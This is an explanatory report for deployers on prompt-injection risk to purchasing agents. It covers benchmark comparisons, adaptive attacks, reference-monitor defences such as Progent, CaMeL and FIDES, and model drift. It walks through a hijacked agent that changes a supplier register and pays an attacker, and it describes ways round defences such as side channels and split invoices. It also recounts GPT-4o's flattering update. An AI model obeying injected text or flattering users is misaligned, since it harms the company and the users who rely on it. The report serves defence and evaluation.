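### How the leading models compared in December 2026

Until recently, buyers had to rely mostly on what each provider chose to publish, which varied a good deal. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for models released up to the spring of 2026. Anthropic reported injection tests on four kinds of work and, for some, showed how attackers' success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI reported a single score for one kind of work, based on known attacks, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

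On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which runs 17 safety benchmarks on leading models from different companies. According to iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3 per cent and 2.5 per cent of the time respectively. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, came last at 94.3 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7 per cent for another downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

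The most resistant models have improved quickly. In Anthropic's July comparison, attacks on Muse Spark, the most resistant model from any other company, succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5 per cent of the time. Five months later, the rate for two of Google's models was below 3 per cent. The July and December figures probably come from different runs or different versions of the attacks, since Opus 5's 2.0 per cent in July would have put it ahead of both Gemini models. Ranks among the top few therefore mean little. But such differences are too small to explain the gap between 2.3 and 94.3 per cent, which makes the choice of model one of the pump company's most important security decisions. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, makes this point about companies that host a downloadable model themselves, which need good behaviour to be built into the model.

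*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. Gray Swan has a written policy on conflicts of interest and publishes its data for each model and environment, so others can check the work. Nvidia's model came last even though Nvidia is helping Gray Swan develop 12 new benchmarks.

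Leading models do much worse on other tests. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight of them as company agents in 147 attack scenarios from seven industries, and every model failed in most of the scenarios. Cohen and Segal work for Alice, an AI safety company that gains from such findings. A low score on Gray Swan's benchmark and a failure rate above half on this one can both be accurate, because the tests differ in their scenarios, their attacks and the access they give the agent. No published score was measured on the pump company's own mailbox, payment system and instructions.

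### When the attacker adapts

Gray Swan's 15 attempts come from a fixed list of attacks, which allows fair comparison between models but tests them only against existing attacks. A real attacker whose first invoice fails can change the second. Adaptive tests adjust the attacks to the defence, so each attempt can be more likely to succeed than the last, and the success rate over k attempts can exceed the formula's value as well as fall below it.

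In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. In *AutoDojo* (June 2026), a classifier meant to detect injections blocked every attack on a fixed list, but adaptive attacks got past it 28.0 per cent of the time. In another case, a researcher reached success rates of roughly 60 to 80 per cent, on a small sample, against a product for which a commissioned test had reported an attack success rate of 0.00 per cent.

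Gray Swan had found the same problem in an earlier competition, where participants broke all of the roughly 50 agents from ten AI companies. Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed benchmarks give a false sense of security, and reports that 15 to 50 per cent of the attacks also worked on other models, so an attacker can develop an attack on one model and use it on another.

Attackers also tend to succeed more often when they can persist within one conversation. Cisco, which makes network equipment and security products, tested 15 models from five companies with single messages and with conversations of several turns. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 3.6 per cent of single messages and 16.2 per cent of conversations. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.7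 and 24.7 per cent. Three Amazon models resisted better in conversation. The models also ranked differently on the two tests, so a buyer could not infer one result from the other. Cisco's attackers talked to the model directly, which is closer to a supplier's agent exchanging messages with the purchasing agent than to a supplier sending a single invoice.

A model's settings also affect its resistance. In Cisco's tests, switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast halved its failure rate in conversations, from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent. Anthropic's coding test found failure rates of 7.03 per cent for Opus 4.8 with thinking and 17.44 per cent without. A deployer who turns thinking off to save money or time may therefore have a much weaker defence than the one reported. With Opus 5 the difference has almost disappeared, at 0.56 and 0.41 per cent.

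Anthropic says that relying on fixed tests is a common mistake, and it also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Its coding test of Opus 5 was less demanding than the figures make it look, because Shade had refined its attacks on earlier models. An attacker who could practise on Opus 5 itself might do better. Some public tests of other models let attackers practise on the model being tested, and Anthropic was still setting up a bounty for outside attackers on Opus 5 when it published the system card.

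### How much a low rate is worth

Strong attacks succeeded within 15 attempts less than half as often against Opus 5 as against its predecessor. The benchmark included only attacks that had worked on several models, and most injections on the public web are cruder. Anthropic also argues that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenario and try hundreds of times. Someone outside the pump company doesn't know how its agent is set up, and every failed invoice adds to the risk of discovery.

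That protection is weaker than it sounds, because anyone can usually rent the model behind the pump company's agent. An attacker can guess at the company's instructions, build a rough copy of the agent and practise on it without alerting anyone. GPT-Red needed only a description of the vending machine and a simulated copy to find attacks that worked on the live agent. Gray Swan's Kolter also warns that attackers are getting better and have begun to use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

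Schneier argues in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that nobody can rule out injection altogether, though defenders have become much better at stopping particular kinds of attack. A commenter objected that the first claim is unproven, because the paper behind it is about a different kind of attack and another model design might do better. The objection is fair, but deployers have to choose among the models that exist now, and none of them blocks every attack on Gray Swan's benchmark.

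An attack that rarely succeeds can still be profitable when it is aimed at many companies. Suppose a criminal sends one injected invoice to each of 5,000 companies that use agents like the pump company's, and each invoice succeeds with probability 0.2 per cent. On average, ten companies pay 4,200 euros each, and the criminal collects 42,000 euros for the cost of 5,000 emails. These averages hold whether or not the successes are independent. The pump company will probably never lose anything to this criminal, but if the attack on it succeeds, the size of its loss depends on what its agent was able to do.

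## Restricting what a hijacked agent can do

Security engineers also assume that some prompt injections will succeed, and they limit the damage with ordinary software that text in the agent's context can't change. OpenAI builds parts of ChatGPT this way, using what it calls source-sink analysis. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system (such as an email), and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (such as sending data to a third party). When ChatGPT is about to send an outsider something it learned in a conversation, a mechanism called Safe Url either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and has the assistant try another way.

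### A check on every action

Such mechanisms are forms of reference monitor, which is software outside the model that checks each action against a policy before the harness carries it out. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor must check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify.

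When the model requests a tool call, the harness first passes the tool's name and the call's details to the monitor. The monitor applies its fixed rules and allows the call, denies it or holds it for a person's approval. If it denies the call, the harness can return the refusal to the model as the tool's result, so the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

The pump company's payment system already checks the agent's access token and the 5,000-euro limit. A monitor could also check each payment against the company's records, allowing the agent to pay only the account in the supplier register and no more than the price of the goods delivered. In June, when the new model tried to pay 4,200 euros for 120 valves, the monitor would have refused, because 120 valves at 21 euros each cost 2,520 euros. The same rule would not have stopped the payment for the injected invoice, because the agent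 changed the register first and then paid the account it found there. The company needs another rule for changes to the register.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* why a language model makes a poor monitor. If it correctly refuses unauthorised requests 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1 per cent. They also recommend that a monitor deny anything its policy does not explicitly allow, and check each request afresh instead of relying on an earlier approval. For example, a clerk's approval of one change to the register in the morning should not cover another change that afternoon.

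### Which abilities to keep apart

A deployer can reduce the risk before writing any such rules by limiting which abilities an agent has at the same time. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could control, and a way to send data out, because an attacker can use an agent with all three to steal the data. Copilot had all three in the EchoLeak exploit.

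Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea to harms other than theft. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it changes state (for example, by paying a bill or editing a record) or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with human approval. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

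The purchasing agent has all three. It reads suppliers' emails, has access to the company's records and payment system, and can pay, edit the register and write to outsiders. It needs the emails to get invoices and the records to check them. If the company removed its power to pay, edit and send messages, the agent could only prepare payments for a clerk.

The company could also divide the work between two sessions. One would read the invoice and fill in a form. The other would check the form against the records and pay, without ever seeing the invoice. This works only if the form's fields are too restricted to hold an instruction. An order-number field that accepts only eight digits meets that condition, but a remarks field could carry untrustworthy text from the invoice to the paying session.

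Meta's diagram of the rule labels any combination of two properties "safe", which is an overstatement. An agent that can read invoices and records but only advise a clerk can still give bad advice. The rule also doesn't distinguish a payment to a known supplier from a payment to a stranger. Three research designs let an agent keep all its abilities but place more precise controls on how it combines them.

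### Rules for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor whose rules depend on the task. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the details of the call. Rules that forbid a call take precedence, and the monitor blocks any call that no rule allows. Because nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, a language model writes them from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text.

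Suppose a buyer asks the purchasing agent to pay the valve supplier's latest invoice. The first policy might let the agent read that supplier's emails, look up the order, the delivery and the supplier's account, and pay up to 5,000 euros. Once the agent has found the account in the register, the policy model can restrict payments to that account. No rule lets the agent change the register, so when the invoice's hidden instruction leads it to request a change, the monitor blocks the request.

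Agents often discover what a task requires only after they start. If the invoice mentions a credit note, the agent may need a tool that the first policy left out. The policy model can propose an update, but by then it has read text that may contain an attack. Progent therefore passes each proposal to a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a change from P to P′ automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), which means the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. Any other change needs approval, as 6 per cent of updates did in the tests.

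Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o and one attempt at each pairing, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, even though the testers automatically approved every expansion of the policy to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. The testers left out two attacks that steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another, because Progent is not designed to prevent them.

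Progent's protection is only as good as its policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a survey of such defences, notes that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and that an injected tool result may lead the update step to loosen the restrictions. The solver detects any loosening, but the approver can still accept it.

### Planning before reading

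CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the agent's steps before any untrusted text arrives. It builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which a planning model sees the user's request but no outside text, and a quarantined model with no tools reads the outside text. As Christodorescu and colleagues explain, the planning model writes a program to complete the task, which ordinary software can analyse. A special interpreter then runs the program, tags each value with its source and the people who may read it, and checks the tags at every tool call. Debenedetti and colleagues call these tags capabilities, the term Hardy used for his solution to the confused deputy problem.

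For an invoice, the program might run as follows:

1. Fetch the supplier's email and open the attached PDF.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the order number and the amount.
3. Look up the order, the delivery and the supplier's account in the company's records.
4. If the amount matches the goods delivered, pay it to that account.
5. Otherwise, pass the invoice to a clerk.

Only the quarantined model reads the false notice about new bank details. The notice could make that model return the wrong amount or order number, but the comparison in step 4 would catch most such errors. The notice cannot add a step that edits the register.

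This protection makes the agent less flexible. If an invoice mentions a price agreement that the program doesn't look up, the planning model can't read the reference and change its plan. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, blame this blind planning for CaMeL's poorer performance on complicated tasks. When outside text has to determine an action, CaMeL asks the user to approve it, so the safety of that action depends on the user's judgement.

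### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the model plan one step at a time and tracks the data the model uses. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label for both trust and access. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a summary of both. So if the purchasing agent writes a message using price lists from two competing suppliers, each allowed to read only its own list, it can't send the message to either of them.

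A simple system of this kind soon stops the agent from doing anything useful. Once the model has read an untrusted email, the system treats all the model's later requests as untrusted, because nobody can determine which part of the context caused them. FIDES therefore stores the email's text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. If the answer can only be yes or no, an attacker controls at most one bit, and a deployer may decide to let the agent act on the answer.

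The monitor then checks the labels at each tool call. Under the strictest form of the integrity policy, it allows a consequential action only if trusted data determined both the choice of tool and every detail of the call. A deployer can relax this for particular details. For example, the policy might require the recipient of a message to come from trusted data, but not its text.

Here is how such a policy might treat the values in a payment:

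| Value | Source | Integrity label | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number on the invoice | Supplier's PDF | Untrusted | Comparison with the register, but not as the payee |
| Account number in the register | Company's register | Trusted | Payee of the payment |
| Amount on the invoice | Supplier's PDF | Untrusted | Comparison with the amount due |
| Amount due for goods delivered | Company's order and delivery records | Trusted | Amount of the payment |
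| Invoice number | Supplier's PDF | Untrusted | Payment reference |

Ordinary software compares the two account numbers and gives the planning model only a yes or no. If they match, the agent pays the account in the register. If they differ, the payment waits while a clerk phones the supplier. An attacker who prints a false account number can delay the payment but not redirect it.

This works only if the register is trustworthy. If the agent could copy the account number from the invoice into the register and read it back later, an ordinary database would return the number without its label, and the monitor would treat it as trusted. In the formal model behind FIDES, whatever a tool writes inherits the label of the data it used. The company would need a register that stores labels or one that rejects untrusted changes. Narisetty and colleagues point out that FIDES as deployed treats data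 as trusted if its label was forgotten.

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, no injection violated the policy when FIDES enforced it. With the checks switched off, 21 attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which relies on information a real deployer wouldn't have. The result therefore shows what FIDES can do with suitable labels, but not how often people would label their own data correctly.

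### Sandboxes for code and browsers

A monitor at the tool boundary works best when each request has a clear meaning, such as a payment of 4,200 euros to a particular account rather than a mouse click at some point on the screen. Agents may also run code or use built-in tools without going through the monitor. Progent can run as a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its tools, without changes to the agent, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it then cannot check the agent's built-in tools.

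Deployers can confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed environment that contains only the files and connections the task needs. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) describes sandboxes, narrow credentials and limits on outbound traffic as ways to contain the damage, most of them borrowed from conventional security. For browser agents, Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which applies its policies to the messages a browser exchanges with a website. A purchase eventually appears in those messages as a request the software can recognise, whatever the agent clicks.

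The pump company could open suppliers' PDFs in a sandbox with no network connection, and let the rest of the agent's software contact only the mail server, the payment system and approved suppliers' agents. Malicious code in a PDF then could not send files to a stranger's server. A hijacked agent could still leak data by email, because it needs the mail server, so the monitor still has to check the recipients and contents of the agent's emails.

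### The first adaptive tests

Defences outside the model fail in different ways from filters. An attacker can beat a filter by rewriting an injection until the filter misses it, but a fixed rule against changing the register applies however persuasive the invoice is. The attacker has to corrupt the rules, find a gap in them or do harm that they allow. Until 2026 there was little evidence on whether this is much harder in practice.

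Narisetty and colleagues, who work for the security company LaunchSafe, warned in June 2026 that researchers had validated these designs only on fixed lists of attacks. Filters and specially trained models had also looked strong on such lists, until Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to these defenses. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge one exception, Progent, whose designers tried adaptive attacks on it and reported that it held up.

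Narisetty and colleagues checked this independently by running Progent on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. The same model wrote Progent's policies. They took eight tasks from each of three groups (banking, messaging and office work) and paired them with all the attacks for that group. They ran the whole study three times, trying each pairing once per run. On average, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent.

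Narisetty and colleagues then wrote an adaptive attack by hand. It presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, hoping to get the policy model to add it to the rules. It succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time, less often than the standard attack. The researchers suspect that the agent obeyed the disguised instruction less often because it sounded less like an order. If so, the low success rate is partly due to a weak attack.

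The averages include the office tasks, in which no attack succeeded even without a defence. For banking and messaging alone, the average attack success rates were about 39 per cent without Progent, 6 per cent with it and 4 per cent under the adaptive attack. Three runs of the same tasks with the same model gave similar results, which shows that the result is reproducible but provides little evidence about other defences, stronger models or more skilful attackers. The study did not test attacks that used only actions the policy already allowed, or attacks optimised with access to the model's weights.

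The result fits the idea that fixed checks outside the model are harder to attack than filters, as Narisetty and colleagues say, but does not establish it. Their company also builds its products on such checks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger support. Its automated adaptive attacks succeeded at most 11 per cent of the time in any task category against Progent and two other system-level defences.

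### What the protection costs

All three designs make agents less useful, though estimates of how much differ widely. The first two rows of the table come from tests with attacks, and the last two from tests without them.

| Design | Tested by | Tasks completed without the defence | With the defence | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Narisetty and colleagues | 45.2% | 27.1% | About 15 times as many model calls |
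| CaMeL | Its designers | 84% | 77% | About 2.8 times as many tokens |
| FIDES, banking tasks | Costa and colleagues | 98.8% | 52.5% | More turns, but no figure |
| FIDES, office tasks | Costa and colleagues | 75.0% | 59.0% | More turns, but no figure |

The large loss with Progent is probably due largely to the small model. Shi and colleagues found that Progent preserved usefulness with GPT-4o, and Ma and colleagues measured losses of at most 7 percentage points across the models they tested. CaMeL did worse in independent tests than in its designers' own. He and colleagues, who were promoting a rival defence, found that CaMeL stopped every attack but reduced usefulness by about 20 per cent and used about five times as many tokens. Ma and colleagues also found that it was the most effective defence, but that it reduced usefulness more than any other defence on four of five models.

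Better models recover some of the loss. FIDES completed 41 per cent of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68 per cent with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that was better at using the hidden variables. But some failures occur because the policy is working as intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and a policy that prevents untrusted text from directing payments will block these tasks even when the file is genuine. A deployer can avoid this by giving the instructions directly or arranging for the file to come from a trusted source.

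People also have to write and maintain the policies. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps, whose developers know what each app does and can list its permissions once. An agent gets only a request in ordinary language. If a user asks it to comment on an issue in a software project, the agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write in the box, so the ideal policy changes.

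The pump company can restrict its agent more easily than the maker of a general assistant can. Its agent does one kind of work with a handful of tools, so staff can write most of the rules once and test them on old invoices. They will have to revise the rules whenever the company adds a tool or a new way of paying. Rules that are too strict send genuine invoices to a clerk, which reduces the savings that justified the agent.

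### What still gets through

An attacker can do harm without making the agent break its rules. Suppose the purchasing agent compares quotes from three approved suppliers, and one quote contains hidden text designed to make that supplier look the most reliable. The agent places a more expensive order than it should have, but the rules allow it because the supplier is approved and the price is below the limit. Shi and colleagues put such manipulation outside Progent's scope because the task legitimately allows the harmful choice.

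Text is a problem for the same reason. In FIDES, an isolated model can summarise emails without exposing the planning model to them, but one of the emails may contain an instruction to make the summary empty. Costa and colleagues note that a deployer could prevent this by requiring trusted data for the contents of messages too. The agent then could not send anyone a summary of outside emails. A corrupted summary could also mislead whoever approves a large invoice, so the pump company's approval screen should take the account and the amount due directly from the company's records.

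He and colleagues distinguish attacks that need an extra tool from attacks that only change the details of a call the agent would have made anyway. Restricting the agent's tools stops an email summariser from sending money. It doesn't stop a bill-paying agent from paying the wrong person, unless the policy also controls the payee. A user can make such control impossible by letting an outsider decide what the agent does. If an employee tells the agent to complete everything on a supplier's to-do list, the supplier can add an item to the list and doesn't need a hidden instruction. Ma and colleagues found that agents without a defence were most vulnerable on tasks of this kind.

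Information can leak without appearing in any message. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such side channels in their own system. For example, if the purchasing agent replied to a supplier only when a competitor's quote was lower, the supplier could infer from getting a reply that the competitor was cheaper, even if the reply contained no confidential price. Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers direct data flows but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. Preventing every such inference would mean blocking most outward actions after the agent had read anything confidential.

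A series of permitted actions can also break a rule that none of them breaks alone. Lotfi and Karim give the example of a clinical agent that brings forward several patients' discharges, each for good reason, until together they violate a required observation period. No attacker is involved. At the pump company, a supplier could split a 12,000-euro invoice into three of 4,000, and the agent would pay them all without approval. Costa and colleagues say that a monitor can be extended to check an agent's past actions as well as its latest one. The company could then require approval when a supplier's invoices for one order exceed 5,000 euros in total.

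## How the model behind an agent changes without notice

A reference monitor's rules stay the same until the deployer edits them, but the model it supervises usually runs on the provider's machines, and the provider can change it at any time. A rule about deliveries would have stopped the overpayments that began when the pump company's provider replaced the model in June, but nobody can write a rule for everything the agent does. The company also relies on the agent to notice an odd invoice or to ask a clerk when an order is ambiguous. Its only evidence that the agent will do these things is how the model behaved in the March tests.

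Model drift is a change over time in how a model responds to the same inputs. An agent can also get worse because its inputs change, which engineers call data drift. If the purchasing agent makes more mistakes in September than in March, the provider may have changed the model, or a large supplier may have started putting several deliveries on one invoice, a layout the model never handled well. The company can tell the two apart by rerunning the agent on the March test invoices. Models choose their words partly at random, so some answers may differ even if nothing has changed, and the company needs a statistical test to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

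Providers announce many of the changes that cause drift. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls a change a silent update if it materially affects behaviour and the provider does not disclose it with a version and a date.

### What can change under one name

Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes into three layers: the model itself, the system around it, and the surface through which a customer reaches it, such as a chat window or a programming interface (API). They note that current rules for AI providers mostly concern the model, while many changes happen in the other two layers.

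A provider can keep a model's name while training it further, which changes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. According to its *Change Log*, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek replaced the preview of its V4 Flash model on 31 July 2026 with a version of the same size and design. DeepSeek had only repeated the post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Customers who used the old name got the new version.

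A provider can also change a model without retraining it, by storing its weights with less numerical precision so that it is cheaper to run. This is called quantisation. The rounding slightly shifts the probabilities from which the model picks each token, which can change its answer. Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, publishes the precision it uses to serve OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b. Abraham and Bucknall found that Groq, another host, served the same weights without stating the precision.

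Some products add the provider's system prompt to the deployer's instructions. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, telling the model to write less. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing showed no harm, but that two models then scored 3 per cent lower on one test in a broader set. Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it. The change also affected the company's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, but not its API. A deployer that builds on such a kit therefore gets the provider's changes to the harness as well as to the model.

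Insiders can change a prompt too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the Grok chatbot with an altered system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Safety classifiers are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block some of them. Microsoft applies a content filter by default to OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, but OpenAI's own API does not have that filter, so the same model can behave differently on each. If the pump company's provider tightened a classifier, the agent might suddenly fail to process invoices for hazardous solvents.

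Routing determines which server, or even which model, handles a request. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of how ChatGPT responds to delusional users, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI may send sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a reasoning model. They found no indication that it does this for API requests. In their tests, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour per turn through the API as in the chat window, although OpenAI offers that API model specifically for evaluating the one in ChatGPT. A buyer who tests a model in a chat window may therefore learn little about how an agent built on it will behave.

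The reasoning budget limits how much a model reasons before it answers. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code from high to medium, because long reasoning made the program seem frozen. It explained the change in a message to users and reversed it a month later after complaints. Less reasoning can also make an agent less resistant to prompt injection, as it did with Claude Opus 4.8.

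Less reasoning can also expose an earlier change in the weights. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice answered questions about self-interest and obedience to its operators much like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. The experiment shows that a deployer should repeat its tests when the reasoning setting changes. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, so the results don't show how often providers' updates have such an effect.

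Other parts of the surrounding system also matter for long tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that context compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a session to save space, now runs in the background by default. Deployers can test for a change like this only if the provider discloses it.

### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias, such as gpt-5, is a name that the provider can point to a newer version. Deployers like aliases because they get improvements without editing their software, but a company that uses an alias has in effect agreed to changes it has not seen.

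DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat pointed to ten documented releases in nineteen months.

| Date | Version behind deepseek-chat | What DeepSeek's log reports |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Better at following instructions |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Better reasoning and role-play |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Merger with a separate coding model |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Better mathematics and coding |
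| 26 December 2024 | V3 | New model, with the API unchanged |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | More accurate tool calls |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | Better use of tools |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Upgrade, with no changes listed |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | Upgrade, with no changes listed |

None of these was a silent update in Abraham and Bucknall's sense, because DeepSeek published a version and a date for each. A deployer who did not read the log could still have missed all of them. If the pump company's agent had used this alias and recorded only the model name it requested, an auditor would have seen the same name beside every payment, whichever version had read the invoice.

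Sometimes the model behind the name changed within days. V3.1-Terminus lasted a week before V3.2-Exp replaced it. DeepSeek's *V3.1-Terminus Comparison Testing* gives a separate address where customers could still reach the older version until 15 October 2025, which left them 16 days to compare the two. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed deepseek-chat to V4 Flash and announced that it would retire the name in July. DeepSeek has redirected the newer names too. Since September, requests for deepseek-v4-flash have gone to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture.

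### What outside tests have found

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the study that made drift widely known, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Each version answered the same questions on eight tasks, with randomness set low. In one task, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

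GPT-4's arithmetic score fell at least partly because the model responded differently to the prompt, which asked it to reason step by step. The March version did so, but the June version mostly did not, giving answers that averaged four characters and calling almost every number composite. Without the request for step-by-step reasoning, the March version scored 59.6 per cent. A prompt tuned to the March version thus lost nearly all its benefit in June. Random variation cannot explain changes of this size. As Kaplan points out, Chen and colleagues also asked the same version twice, and its answers differed 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of the time. On a second arithmetic task, 67.6 per cent of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June.

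Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots, both available at the time. Their results show what a customer on an alias experiences when the alias moves to a new snapshot, but not that a fixed snapshot changes. Later writers have sometimes misread the study. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites its finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, and wrongly states that this happened without any version change.

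Chishti and colleagues also report their own small test on Claude models. A database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every check one day and failed a security check the next, which they take as a sign of a silent change. They made three to five attempts at each prompt, so ordinary randomness could explain the result equally well.

Chauvin and colleagues searched on a much larger scale for models that had changed while their names stayed the same. Some providers return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. The researchers tested 189 endpoints, each of which is the address at which one provider serves one model. They sent the letter "x" to every endpoint each hour for more than four months and asked for one token in reply. The ten providers included OpenAI, xAI and several hosts of open-weight models, whose weights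 anyone can download.

Log probabilities fluctuate even when nobody changes the model, because servers process requests in groups and on different hardware. The researchers therefore compared each endpoint's average over 24 hours with its average over the next 24. They flagged a change only if the difference was both large and at least 12 standard deviations above what was usual for that endpoint.

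They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because the sample contained many such models. But the rate of change also differed between providers. By the published figures, OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three changes in 11.3 years of combined observation, or about one per endpoint every four years. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or about one per endpoint a year. Published weights therefore give a customer little information about which version a host is running. The researchers detected no change on any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which suggests that providers can keep snapshots stable when they want to.

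Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. The method also cannot show whether a change made the answers better, worse or no different in practice. Its strict threshold probably missed small changes. It works only where providers return log probabilities, which 23 per cent of reachable endpoints did on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers.

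Kirgis and colleagues measured behaviour directly, using 14 scenarios from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench. In each, a second model plays a user with conspiratorial or manic ideas for 20 turns. A grader counts harmful responses, such as treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as suggesting professional help. In the benchmark's original run in August 2025, the model that OpenAI served as gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. When Kirgis and colleagues ran the same scenarios in October on the model served under that name, helpful behaviour was more common than harmful.

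GPT-4o behaved about the same on both occasions, so a difference in the test procedure is less likely to have caused the reversal. Still, 14 conversations is a small sample, and OpenAI documents gpt-5-chat-latest as an alias for whichever version ChatGPT currently uses. A test of a dated snapshot remains informative for as long as the snapshot stays fixed, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that testing for safety is "practically for naught" if the model can change the next day. But they are right that a result for an alias can become outdated within weeks, and a deployer would not know when.

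### Two faults that providers acknowledged

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to several changes that had each looked useful alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

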